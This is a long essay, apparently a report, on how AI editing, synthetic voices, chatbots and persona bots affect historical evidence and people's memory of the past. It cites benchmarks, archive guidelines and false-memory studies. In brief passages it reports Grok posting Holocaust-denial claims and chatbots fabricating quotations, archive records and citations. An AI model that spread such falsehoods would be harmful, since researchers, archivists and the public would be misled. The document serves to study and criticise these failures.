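with each value between 0 and 255. A pure red of 255 gives a grey of 76, and so does a medium green of 130. If the strikers are holding a flag, its shade of grey can't settle whether it was green or red, and a red one would make them look like communists. Old film adds another complication. Many photographers in the early 1930s still used orthochromatic film, which barely registered red light, so a red flag came out almost black. Colouring software chooses whatever is typical of similar objects in its training pictures. The digitiser microship, in *Archiving Meets AI*, places the shift from restoration to interpretation at about this point, and describes inventing "a reasonable dress color and skin tone" for clients' pictures. Colouring invents far more than cropping but is easier to undo. Many programs leave the original brightness alone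 and lay colour over it, so converting the copy back to grey gives something close to the scan.

The men at the back of the crowd are blurry, so the editor sharpens them. Ordinary sharpening only increases the contrast along existing edges, but AI upscaling adds detail that the scan doesn't contain. If a face occupies 20 by 20 pixels, the scan holds 400 brightness values for it. Enlarging it four times in each direction requires 6,400, and the model fills in the rest based on what faces generally look like. In 2020 an upscaling tool from Duke University turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. A striker's granddaughter might recognise her grandfather in a face that the software made up. She could recover roughly what the scan contained by shrinking the picture again, but she would have to know that somebody had enlarged it. For its competitions, FIAP (2025),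 an international federation of photographers, permits AI editing only if it is based exclusively on pixel data that the camera captured.

The torn corner held half of a placard, and the surviving half reads "NO". A model asked to fill the gap might write "NO SURRENDER" where the real placard said "NO VIOLENCE". The rest of the picture would be unharmed, but a viewer could no longer see where the tear was. Under the Venice Charter of 1964, restoration of historic buildings "must stop at the point where conjecture begins", and any unavoidable new work has to look new. The code that FIAF (1998), the international federation of film archives, used until 2025 similarly allowed restorers to complete what was incomplete, but not to distort the original or its maker's intentions. Film restorers often take the missing piece from another surviving print. The equivalent for Pruitt would be to look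 for a second copy of the newspaper.

When the editor animates the picture, most of what the viewer sees is invented. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second contains 240 frames, and at most one of them came from the camera. In that frame Pruitt's right arm is half raised. If he goes on to punch the air, he is rousing the crowd, and if he turns his palm down, he is calming it. The photograph doesn't show which he did, but the model has to generate one. A viewer could extract the original frame from the clip only if they knew which one it was.

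The last addition is sound, all of which is invented, because a photograph contains none. MyHeritage left speech out of its Deep Nostalgia animations to discourage abuse. Even if the text of Pruitt's speech survived and the editor used only those words, the editor would still have to decide how loudly he spoke, where he paused and whether anyone cheered.

### Anthony Bourdain's voice

Morgan Neville faced nearly the same choice when he made *Roadrunner* (2021), a documentary about Anthony Bourdain, the chef and television presenter who died in 2018. Neville wanted viewers to hear lines that Bourdain had written but had never been recorded saying. He had a company train a voice model on hours of recordings, and used it for under a minute of the film. One of the lines came from a private email in which Bourdain asked a friend whether he was happy. Neville did not disclose in the film that the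 voice was synthetic. Viewers found out from his interviews, in which he also said that most people would not be able to tell which other lines were synthetic.

Neville said he had checked with Bourdain's widow, Ottavia Busia, and his literary executor, and that they thought Bourdain would have been "cool with that". Busia replied publicly that she had not said that.

The best defence of the film is that the words were Bourdain's own. Jennifer Petrucelli, a producer who finds archive footage for documentaries, explains in IndieWire's *Is There an Ethical Path for GenAI in Documentaries?* that this isn't enough, because a voice also carries emphasis, mood and sometimes a joke, and no machine can determine how Bourdain would have delivered the line. Listeners know they are hearing an interpretation when an actor reads a dead man's diary, but they can't separate the interpretation from the evidence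 when the voice seems to be his own.

A caption would have solved most of this problem, but consent would not have, because the people misled were the audience. *The Andy Warhol Diaries* (2022) used a synthetic version of Warhol's voice to read from his diaries, with the estate's consent, and told viewers so. Rachel Antell, Petrucelli's colleague, finds nothing deceptive in it and points out that Warhol often talked about wanting to be like a machine.

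### Rules for documentary makers

The Archival Producers Alliance, led by Petrucelli, Antell and Stephanie Jenkins, began in the summer of 2023 after an encounter with what Clark, in *AI Unbiased*, calls "fake archival". In its first open letter, *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines*, the alliance objected to synthetic historical voices that audiences mistook for real ones, and to generated "historical" images in films that could have used real images. The alliance published guidelines in September 2024. They are voluntary, but Ken Burns and the International Documentary Association were among those who endorsed them.

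PBS Standards' *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries* summarises guidelines on primary sources, transparency, the law and simulations of people. Editors should put a temporary watermark on generated material so that nobody mistakes it for archive footage, and keep a cue sheet with the prompt, software version, date and timecode of each item. The film can inform audiences through captions, narration, a distinctive frame or a change in the shape of the picture, as long as an average viewer can tell what is synthetic.

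The Archival Producers Alliance doesn't ban using generative AI to make a real person say or do something they never did, or to create a realistic scene that never happened, but it says film-makers should be "extra diligent" when they do. An early draft put more weight on consent, but the alliance softened it because a politician under investigation would refuse. The alliance asks for extra care with people who can't consent, including the dead. Consent is easier with a living subject. *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (Squire, 2025) describes a documentary called *On Top*, whose subject, Jaime, wrote diaries before transitioning and taking hormones. The director used software to recreate Jaime's earlier voice from old recordings, and Jaime took part throughout.

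The guidelines have two weak points. They don't cover "minor alteration" such as retouching, restoration and upscaling, although upscaling can give a blurred striker a stranger's face. Labels are also easily lost. A student who finds one scene on YouTube won't see a notice at the start of the film. Antell accepts that a watermark on the picture is one of the few safeguards, and that film-makers dislike it because it takes viewers out of the story.

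### What archives and museums have added since

The alliance and the Association of Moving Image Archivists founded the Trust in Archives Initiative in 2025. The initiative's *New Tools to Support Archives in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) announced a toolkit that includes questions for checking whether a donated recording is genuine and standard terms for describing altered material. Bedoya Huerta (2026), in *Trust in Archives Initiative*, describes two clauses that archives can add to their licences. One forbids any use of AI on the footage, and the other allows limited use with disclosure, review and approval. These clauses may achieve more than a code of ethics, which binds only the profession, because a film-maker who breaks a licence can be taken to court. But they can't protect the millions of historical pictures already online and out of copyright.

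FADGI, a group of US federal agencies that sets standards for digitising collections, is developing terms for these changes. Its *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft published for comment in August, sorts them into three classes, and most of the steps in Pruitt's photograph fit one of them. Reducing noise or correcting the colour balance is "AI-assisted". Replacing a damaged region with generated content is "AI-modified", because the result is still based on an existing source. A picture made from a text prompt is "AI-generated". The boundary between the first two depends on whether the software intentionally alters "meaningful content", so a program that deleted the thrown stone by mistake would seem to count as "AI-assisted". The draft also suggests that archives record, where useful, that no AI was used on an item, and that they distinguish what they have verified from what they have only been told.

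Museums also have a new code, which the International Council of Museums (ICOM, 2026) adopted in Paris on 25 June. Museums must mark all copies "clearly and permanently" as facsimiles, and should make every effort to present an accurate historical record when they teach with digital tools. Permanent marking is harder for a digital file than for a plaster cast, since a screenshot strips out any provenance data attached to the file. AVICOM (2026), the council's committee on audiovisual and new technologies, expects to contribute to more detailed guidelines on the responsible use of AI.

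Other recent guidance mostly addresses different problems. The Archives and Records Association's *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* help archivists in the UK and Ireland prepare collections for AI tools to search and summarise. The American Historical Association's 2025 principles on AI focus on teaching and warn that AI systems invent sources and quotations.

### Reconstruction as teaching

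Teachers and film-makers have good reasons to go beyond the surviving record. Camera owners recorded some people constantly and others hardly at all, so a film that used only genuine footage would repeat that imbalance. The directors of the Archival Producers Alliance accept this as a legitimate reason to generate images, along with the need to show a time or place for which few pictures exist.

Peter Jackson's film about the First World War, *They Shall Not Grow Old* (2018), is probably the best-known example. His team took footage from the Imperial War Museum, slowed it to a natural speed by generating extra frames, and coloured it. They hired lip-readers to work out what soldiers were saying and actors to speak the lines. Many viewers said the men seemed like real people for the first time. Luke McKernan, a curator at the British Library, rejects such claims. "Colourisation does not bring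 us closer to the past," he said in 2020, arguing that it widens the gap. He has a point, because the sense of closeness in such a film comes partly from what was added. But Jackson's sources are in a public museum, his methods are publicly known, and the lip-readers at least based their guesses on the soldiers' visible lip movements.

Scholars who build computer models of ruined temples and lost towns set out conditions for this kind of work in the London Charter, finished in 2009. Under the charter, makers should tell users whether a model shows the existing state of a site, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothesis, and how much is uncertain. They should also document their sources and reasoning, so that others can dispute details such as a particular wall or window. The alliance similarly asks film-makers to take as much care over a generated scene as over a traditional re-enactment.

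Generative AI makes these conditions harder to meet. An archaeologist can explain why she gave a temple six columns, but a film-maker usually can't explain why a model gave a striker a particular coat. The alliance's directors also note that most physical audiovisual archives remain undigitised, so models learn from an incomplete record. That weakens the argument from missing people, because a model has the least data on people who were left out of photographs and films, and will fill the gap with patterns from data about others.

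A history teacher could still make good use of Pruitt's photograph by showing the class the scan first, with its scratches and missing corner, and then two animations, one in which he punches the air and one in which he gestures to calm the crowd. She could then ask the students which animation is right and what evidence they would need to tell.

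## How well do chatbots speak about the dead, and as them?

A class can check two animations of Samuel Pruitt against the photograph, but it often has nothing to check a chatbot's answer about him against. It therefore matters how often chatbots get history right.

### How accurate are the answers?

Chatbots now do very well on school history exams. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the history papers from Poland's school-leaving exam for 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while students averaged 44.1%. Even the weakest model placed at or above the 94th percentile of students. The papers and official answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

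The remaining mistakes would worry a historian. One question asked students to put sources in chronological order. Six of the eight models ordered them by when the events described took place instead of when the sources were written, as if a 1900 memoir about a battle in 1800 dated from 1800. Some essay topics called for an argument against the stated thesis, and GPT-5.4 failed to make one in two-thirds of its attempts. Essays on the wrong side scored almost the same as those on the right side, averaging 14.68 out of 15 compared with 14.69.

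Chatbots have more trouble with obscure and disputed events. Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The best combination of chatbot and language was accurate about half the time, and the worst 30% of the time or less. The chatbots were more accurate on general questions about the Holocaust than on questions about lesser-known massacres. The team collected the answers in September 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots. But the weakness on less familiar history has not disappeared. In the Polish exam, six of the eight models scored between 2.3 and 10.8 points lower on Polish history than on world history.

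*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five mid-sized models, all well behind today's best, on 500 events from 45 countries and regions. In each case, a government or movement had promoted a false version of what happened. The models wrote about every event in eleven formats, and other language models judged whether each answer was closer to the researchers' factual account or their revisionist one. When requests were neutral, between 11% and 32% of answers strayed from the factual account, depending on the model. Few endorsed the false version outright. More often they softened or left out the worst facts, as when someone calls a famine caused by the state "agricultural difficulties". Museum labels and social media posts were among the worst formats, and fact checks and textbook passages among the best. Asked for a museum label about the 1957 explosion of a Soviet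 nuclear waste tank, one model described a burst dam instead.

When the researchers explicitly asked for the revisionist version, between 81% and 97% of answers departed from the factual one. They call this a systemic failure, which seems too harsh for some of the requests. A teacher may want an example of Soviet propaganda for her class to analyze, and a debate speech is supposed to argue one side. No historians helped build the test, and human raters checked only 30 answers.

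### Who said it?

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could identify who wrote thousands of quotations. The models had to answer from memory, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. The two best, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were right about a quarter of the time, and several others were right less than 10% of the time. The top two were about ten percentage points more accurate on quotations from white men than on those from any other group, even though the researchers had matched the quoted authors for fame.

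Models do far better when the prompt includes the source. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the quotation and its author, it failed to name the right person in only about 4% of answers on one of their two data sets. Strong models can also copy accurately. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often models answering medical questions backed their claims with exact quotations. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the word-for-word check, as did 98.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's, compared with only 69% of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's.

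A web search may not find the right source, though. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article. More than 60% of the answers were wrong, according to Fortune (2025). The center also reported in Columbia Journalism Review that the tools fabricated links, and that the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Users can't rely on a chatbot to check a reference either. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 100 computer science references, half of them invalid, and let them search online. The models averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

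None of these researchers counted how often chatbots make up quotes for famous dead people, so the rate of that error remains unclear.

### Archives that never existed

Chatbots also invent references, and librarians and archivists receive requests for the nonexistent records. In late 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives document wars since the nineteenth century, warned researchers about the problem. Its *Important notice* lists invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of the inventions, the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. Models invent such references the way they invent quotations, by continuing familiar patterns.

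The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, and some of these cite documents that don't exist. Sarah Falls, who oversees the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A librarian can look for a published book in other libraries' catalogues, but a letter may survive in only one box, possibly misfiled. The library plans to ask researchers to check their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and it will probably limit the time its staff spend on verification. heise online's *AI* describes the ICRC as the latest of a growing number of institutions to report the problem.

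The notice also says that a missing reference does not mean the ICRC is withholding information. Someone searching for a grandfather's prisoner-of-war file with a precise catalogue number could easily suspect a cover-up when the archive finds nothing.

The ICRC overstates its case when it says that chatbots cannot indicate that no information exists. Current models can decline to answer, but they don't always do so when they should. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a group of questions, including some they should decline because nobody at the time could have known the answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on the group as a whole.

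### Grok and the Holocaust

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on his social network, X. In May 2025 it expressed scepticism that six million Jews died in the Holocaust, "as numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". That week xAI announced that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions had led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company promised to publish the instructions and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Grok's posts attributed the Holocaust answer to the same change, but a chatbot's explanation of its mistakes is also generated text and doesn't prove what caused them.

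In November 2025 Grok replied in French beneath a post by a convicted Holocaust denier. It repeated a standard claim of deniers, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus, not for mass murder. The SS murdered about a million Jews at Auschwitz, most of them in the gas chambers. The Auschwitz Memorial objected publicly. Grok later posted that the reply was wrong, and it answered accurately when the Associated Press asked it about Auschwitz that week.

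Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Several ministers reported the posts to the Paris prosecutor and alerted the country's digital regulator, and two human rights groups filed a complaint. The prosecutor's office added the posts to its existing investigation of X and said it would examine how the chatbot worked. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices.

Of the five models Ortu and colleagues tested, Grok-3-mini, a smaller model from the same company, strayed from the facts least often. A good average offers little reassurance, though, because one bad answer under a denier's post can spread across a social network.

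### How a persona chatbot makes an answer

A persona chatbot, which answers as the dead person, builds its reply a word or part of a word at a time, by estimating

P(next word | instructions, retrieved passages, conversation so far).

The developer writes the instructions and chooses which passages the software can retrieve. Training determines how the model turns all of this into probabilities.

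The instructions describe the person and often include sample answers for the model to imitate. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) prints instructions for portraying Abraham Lincoln, with a sample answer that mentions the death of his son Willie and his steadfast "commitment to justice and equality". The facts about Willie are true, but the sentences sound like a modern biography rewritten in the first person, and the model will imitate that style.

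To retrieve passages, software converts the user's question and each stored text into long lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then adds the closest matches to the prompt. The stored texts could be the person's own writing, such as Lincoln's letters, but they don't have to be. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (Wampfler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Digital Einstein, an animated figure that talks with visitors. The team had GPT-4o write conversations on 62 topics and used these to steer the figure from one subject to the next. The figure retrieves snippets of past conversations, and Einstein's own words enter mainly through what GPT-4o learned in training. Visitors can also move a slider to make him more neurotic.

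A model's training data usually contains far more writing about a famous person than by them. Lincoln's collected works fill eight main volumes, while other people have written some 15,000 books about him, along with school essays, film scripts and quotations falsely attributed to him. Developers then train the model to be helpful and to avoid hateful statements. A chatbot speaking as Lincoln therefore mixes his voice with those of his biographers and a polite modern assistant.

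### From remorseful Nazis to better pastiche

Historical Figures, an app released in January 2023, showed how badly chatbots can speak as the dead. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 to simulate conversations with about 20,000 people from the past. Users soon posted screenshots of Nazi leaders expressing remorse for the persecution of the Jews. The real Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS, told his officers in October 1943 that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history. Decades of writing that condemns the Nazis and training against hateful speech both make a model more likely to apologise. The app warned that its figures might be inaccurate, but a pupil couldn't tell from such a general warning that the remorse was invented.

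*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) describes another early test, in which Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was then alive and took part. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, then showed readers his answer to each alongside four generated ones. Twenty-five experts on his work picked the real answer 51% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%.

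People who died a century ago can't answer new questions, so Underwood and colleagues relied on what was written at the time, basing 866 questions on 187 English-language sources from 1831 to 1930. One asks the model to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had introduced it, and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous policy paper. A model that credits Macaulay sounds more like a British government report from 1882 than like Basu.

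On questions of this sort, another language model scored each answer by comparing it with the genuine text and several wrong ones, on a scale where genuine texts average 90. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26.0, and GPT-5.6, from the summer of 2026, scored highest at 71.7. GPT-5.4's score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers gave it the wrong author or period. The best models also match the style of a given decade closely, but they overdo it. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women are exaggeratedly pious. These faults may be fixable, because the reasoning models could usually tell the genuine text from their own weak answers when given both.

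A chatbot playing a historical figure can also abandon that person's views when questioned. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models imitate Darwin and other historical figures, and measured whether the models' internal signals still separated true statements from false ones. On a scale where a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1, training Llama 3.3 70B on sample dialogue raised the score of the person's outdated beliefs by only 0.05. When that model stated such a belief and was then asked "Are you sure?", it stood by the belief 14% of the time. A more intensive method of character training raised this to 62%. So if a visitor presses a simulated Darwin about the ether, the substance that Victorian physicists thought carried light, it may abandon a view that the real Darwin probably held.

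### Models that have never read about the future

If later writing distorts a chatbot's imitation of a dead person, one remedy is to leave that writing out of the training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion words and word fragments published between 1700 and 1913. The training text for a similar model, Talkie-1930, stops at the end of 1930.

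It is hard to keep knowledge of later events out of a model meant to know only the past. Talkie-1930 could name the American president of 1936. TypewriterLM gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its makers traced these to later volumes of journals that the library had catalogued under the year the series began. Such leaks were rare, occurring for under 1% of the later events tested, even on the looser of two measures.

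Chatting with these models is also a poor way to learn what happened before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct further information for only 6.2% of the events it was asked about, and Talkie-1930 for 34.5%. They are better at estimating how likely a sentence was at the time. Talkie-1930 beat the modern open models in Chronologic at telling genuine period answers from false ones by their probability, although it scored only 32.9 when it had to write answers itself. A historian of manners could eventually use such a model to test whether a piece of advice from 1910 would have seemed strange in 1880, but Underwood and colleagues think none is good enough yet.

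Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date can't recover what people never wrote down. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, so it reflects people who published books, mostly in the United States and Britain. A striker in Pruitt's crowd who left no letters is missing from these models, just as from the others.

### Three ways to let the dead answer

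Suppose a museum visitor asks a Holocaust survivor who has since died whether he ever forgave the guards.

A chatbot that generates its answers freely will almost certainly answer even when the person never spoke about the subject, as the simulated Lincoln did about nuclear weapons. If the survivor never spoke about forgiveness, the answer will resemble what other survivors said, or what people like to hear from them.

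The museum could instead have the software search transcripts of the survivor's interviews and show the relevant passage with its date and source. This is practical because strong models copy text accurately, provided the software can also reply that the transcripts contain nothing on the subject. But exact quotations can still mislead, just as an editor could arrange Marian Holt's own sentences into a recantation. A survivor may have said one thing in 1946 and another in 1995, and a model that confuses the dates may present the earlier view as his final one.

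Dimensions in Testimony, a USC Shoah Foundation project, uses recorded interviews with survivors. Pinchas Gutter, one of the first to take part, answered well over a thousand questions on camera. When a visitor asks a question, software transcribes it and plays the recorded answer that fits best, so the visitor hears only words Gutter said. The system has no answer to a question that nobody asked him, and Kozlovski and Makhortykh note that speech recognition errors can lead to poor matches. A poor match can mislead visitors by presenting a genuine statement as the answer to a different question, but they will often notice that it doesn't fit.

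Kozlovski and Makhortykh examine whether generative AI should extend recorded testimony from Holocaust survivors. They apply a principle from the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, which allows a digital copy of a person if there is consent, the copy has some benefit, people are told what it is, there is protection against harm, and the situation doesn't call for the real person. The last condition is the hardest for testimony to meet, because a witness's words count as evidence only if they come from someone who was there. If a generated survivor gets one detail of a camp wrong, Holocaust deniers could use the error to cast doubt on the genuine recordings.

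Museums that want open-ended conversation can avoid the problem by inventing the character, so that no real person's reputation is at stake. *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) suggests a factory owner who defends working conditions that visitors will find appalling, so that they argue back. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes a Viking sorceress who tells fortunes, which visitors don't expect to be reliable. It warns that the more a conversation concerns real history, the more protection against misinformation it needs.

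There is little evidence that any of these designs helps people learn. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues built a chatbot of Leonardo da Vinci and found that people who talked to it and read his journal learned more effectively, and were more motivated to learn about him, than people who only read the journal. This supports offering a chatbot alongside the documents, but doesn't show that it can replace them. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, describes HistoryLens, a tool that lets students question historical figures. A useful trial of such a tool would also test whether it leaves students with false beliefs about what the person said.

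## Do fabricated images change what people remember?

For about twenty years, psychologists have tested whether pictures give people false ideas about the past, mostly using photographs altered by hand. They show people a fake picture of a public event and then ask what happened. The fakes change people's answers, sometimes by a lot. But a false sentence can mislead about as many people as a fake video. Warning people that a picture is fake doesn't reliably cancel its effect.

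A *false memory* is a recollection of something the person never experienced. A *false belief* is thinking an event happened when it didn't, whether or not the person recalls anything about it. A fake can also change an *attitude*, such as how someone feels about protests. After seeing the fake hospital clip of Marian Holt, one voter might later "remember" watching her recant on the evening news, another might believe she recanted but recall no particular report, and a third might just like her less.

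The results depend heavily on what researchers count as a memory. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, tabulates experiments in which researchers falsely suggested to adults that something had happened to them as children. In one experiment on 51 college students, which used events such as spilling a punchbowl at a wedding, 26% reported some recollection of the false event, but only 12% had a full false memory of it.

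### Tiananmen Square and Rome

Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, altered photographs of two protests. In the famous 1989 picture of a man standing in front of a line of tanks in Beijing, they added a crowd on both sides of the tanks. In a picture of a peaceful march in Rome against the Iraq war, they put police and aggressive-looking demonstrators among the marchers. UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007) puts the number of participants at 299. They were 187 Italian students, average age 22, and 112 people aged 50 to 84. Each person saw a real or altered version of each picture, read a caption naming the event, turned the page and answered questions from memory.

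People who saw the altered Beijing picture thought more protesters had taken part, but the students among them didn't rate the event as more violent. People who saw the altered Rome picture recalled more fighting, damage and injuries, and rated the march as more violent and more negative. They were also less willing to join future protests. Elizabeth Loftus told Live Science, in *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*, that such pictures were "potentially a form of human engineering".

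The size of the effect is easiest to see in numbers of people. A teaching summary, *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, reports that 34% of the students who saw the real Rome picture said there were injuries, compared with 67% of those who saw the altered one. The difference is

67 − 34 = 33 people in every hundred.

Assuming the altered picture pushed nobody the other way, about 34 of every 100 students who see it would have said there were injuries anyway, 33 say so because of the picture, and 33 still don't say so. Only 91 students saw the real Rome picture and 96 the altered one, so the number who say so because of the picture could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 47 in 100.

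Most of the students were women studying psychology, and everyone answered right after seeing the pictures. Some may also have barely remembered the march. If so, they had little to go on except the photograph, and it was reasonable to treat it as evidence. They would still have ended up with a false belief, but because the picture filled a gap in their knowledge rather than altering an existing memory.

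### Events that never happened

In May 2010 the online magazine Slate asked its readers how they had felt about recent political events. Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013) analysed the answers of 5,269 participants in *False memories of fabricated political events*. Each reader saw pictures and captions for three real events and one of five invented ones. In one invented event, Barack Obama shook hands with the president of Iran, and in another, George W. Bush entertained a baseball star at his ranch just after Hurricane Katrina.

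Half of the readers said they remembered the invented event, including 27% who said they remembered seeing it. The other 23% said they remembered it happening but not seeing it, which is closer to a false belief. The share who said they remembered the event ranged from 31% for Bush's guest to 68% for an advertisement in which Hillary Clinton attacked Obama over his links to a controversial pastor. Clinton never ran the advertisement, but one reader wrote that it "solidified my disgust with Mrs. Clinton as a candidate".

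People were more likely to remember invented events that suited their politics. The odds of remembering Bush's guest were about three times as high for liberals as for conservatives, and the odds of remembering having seen Obama's handshake were about twice as high for conservatives as for liberals. In a follow-up with 205 people, invented events seemed more realistic and easier to imagine when they fitted a person's opinion of the politician's party. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fake News Can Lead to False Memories* reports a study of 3,140 Irish voters before a referendum on abortion. The study's lead author, Gillian Murphy, expects voters elsewhere to form false memories of invented scandals, especially ones that make the other side look bad.

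The Slate experiment can't show how much the pictures mattered, because nobody read the captions without them. But the captions may account for much of the effect. One of the five pictures was a genuine photograph of Dick Cheney glaring at John Edwards in a debate, with a false caption, and 65% of readers remembered the quarrel the caption described, the second-highest rate of the five. That story may also have been easier to accept because it distorted a real exchange.

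### A clip or a sentence

In their paper *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) compared fake videos with plain text. They asked 436 people, with an average age of 25, about six film remakes, two of them invented. Everyone read a sentence or two about each remake and also watched clips for three of them. The clips of invented remakes were deepfakes that put another actor's face into the original film.

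| Invented remake | Remembered after text alone | Remembered after text and deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining*, with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 39% | 40% |
| *The Matrix*, with Will Smith | 45% | 39% |
| *Indiana Jones*, with Chris Pratt | 44% | 42% |
| *Captain Marvel*, with Charlize Theron | 70% | 75% |

The four rates averaged 49.5% for text and 49% for text with a deepfake, so adding the clip made almost no difference overall. None of the differences for individual films was statistically significant. The rate for *Captain Marvel* was probably so high because a real film of that name had come out a year before the invented remake.

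The measure was loose, since it counted people as remembering a remake if they claimed only to have heard of it. But by the same measure, people remembered some real remakes no better than fabricated ones. Among those who read only the description, 43% remembered the real remake of *Total Recall*, slightly fewer than remembered the fabricated remake of *The Matrix* with Will Smith.

Murphy and colleagues describe similar results from earlier studies. In one, deepfakes of invented news stories didn't reliably cause more false memories than text did. In another, about a childhood balloon ride that never took place, a false description produced false memories in 80% of people and an altered photograph in 50%. One explanation is that readers have to imagine more of the scene than people who see a photograph or video, and may later mistake what they imagined for something they saw.

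Video seems to matter more when people need persuading. Murphy and colleagues also describe a 2010 experiment in which some people watched an altered video of a fellow participant cheating at a gambling task, while others were only told that such a video existed. Those who watched it were three times as likely to sign a statement saying they had witnessed the cheating. So a false headline about Holt's recantation might give as many voters a vague memory of it as the clip would, but a sceptical voter would probably find the clip harder to dismiss. These results also suggest that a chatbot's false answer about Samuel Pruitt, the invented labour leader, could mislead people as effectively as an animation of him.

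### Pictures edited by AI

The altered photographs in the older experiments took some skill to make, but *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) used AI tools that anyone can buy. Its 200 American participants looked at 24 pictures, including holiday and news photographs, then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set. One group saw the same pictures again. Another saw them with AI edits to 12, such as an added military vehicle or a different expression on a woman's face. The last two groups saw five-second AI videos, one group's made from the original pictures and the other's from the edited set.

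Everyone then answered questions about the original pictures. The figures below are for the 12 pictures that had edited versions.

| Second set | Wrong answers | Out of 12 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 18.9% | 2.3 |
| Videos of original pictures | 23.7% | 2.8 |
| Edited pictures | 31.4% | 3.8 |
| Videos of edited pictures | 38.7% | 4.6 |

These percentages are shares of answers, not of people who formed a false memory. The 38.7% means that the average person in that group got 4.6 answers wrong, about 2.4 more than the average person who saw only originals. People in that group were also more confident in their wrong answers.

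The evidence that video distorts memory more than a still picture does is weaker. People gave more wrong answers after seeing videos of edited pictures than after seeing the edited pictures, but the researchers don't list that difference as significant. Correct answers did fall significantly, from 53.9% to 43.8%.

Edits to people caused the most errors. In the group that saw videos of edited pictures, 45.3% of answers about people were wrong. One question was whether a bride had been smiling in the original, and that edit was much like the smiles Matt Loughrey added to the Tuol Sleng portraits.

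The experiment probably overstates the effect somewhat. The comparison group saw the original pictures twice, so they had more practice remembering them than people who saw an original once and then an edited version. A wrong answer also isn't necessarily a vivid false memory, because people could only agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and some must have guessed.

### How people lose track of the source

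Psychologists usually explain these errors through *source monitoring*, the process of working out where a memory came from. Memories carry no record of their origin, so people judge it from how vivid, detailed, familiar and plausible the memory seems. They usually get it right, but sometimes they credit a detail to the wrong source.

In an experiment by Loftus and John Palmer, people watched a film of a car crash. Those who were then asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other were more likely to report broken glass, though the film showed none. A participant in the AI experiment who remembers the military vehicle did see it in a picture, but mistakenly thinks it was in the first picture rather than the second.

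Over time, people may also remember a claim but forget that it came from an unreliable source, which psychologists call the *sleeper effect*. But most experiments on fake pictures tested people within minutes, so forgetting can't explain much of the results. Nash (2018), in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, suggests two other explanations. A picture of riot police may make unrest easier to think about, and people may take that ease as a sign that they already knew about it. The picture may also remind them of real unrest elsewhere, which they then associate with the wrong event.

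The sleeper effect could still matter outside the laboratory. A student might watch a labelled animation in which Pruitt punches the air, and a year later remember the raised fist but not the label. None of these experiments ran long enough to test this.

### Do warnings and labels work?

In 2013 Nash showed 203 British adults a photograph of the torch relay before the London Olympics. One group saw the real picture, with cheering crowds. Another saw a version with protesters' placards, riot police and a worried runner. A third group saw the altered version with a prominent note saying it had been "Photoshopped". Everyone estimated how many spectators in every thousand had come to protest. The median answer was 5 for the real picture, 35 for the altered one and 10 for the altered one with the note.

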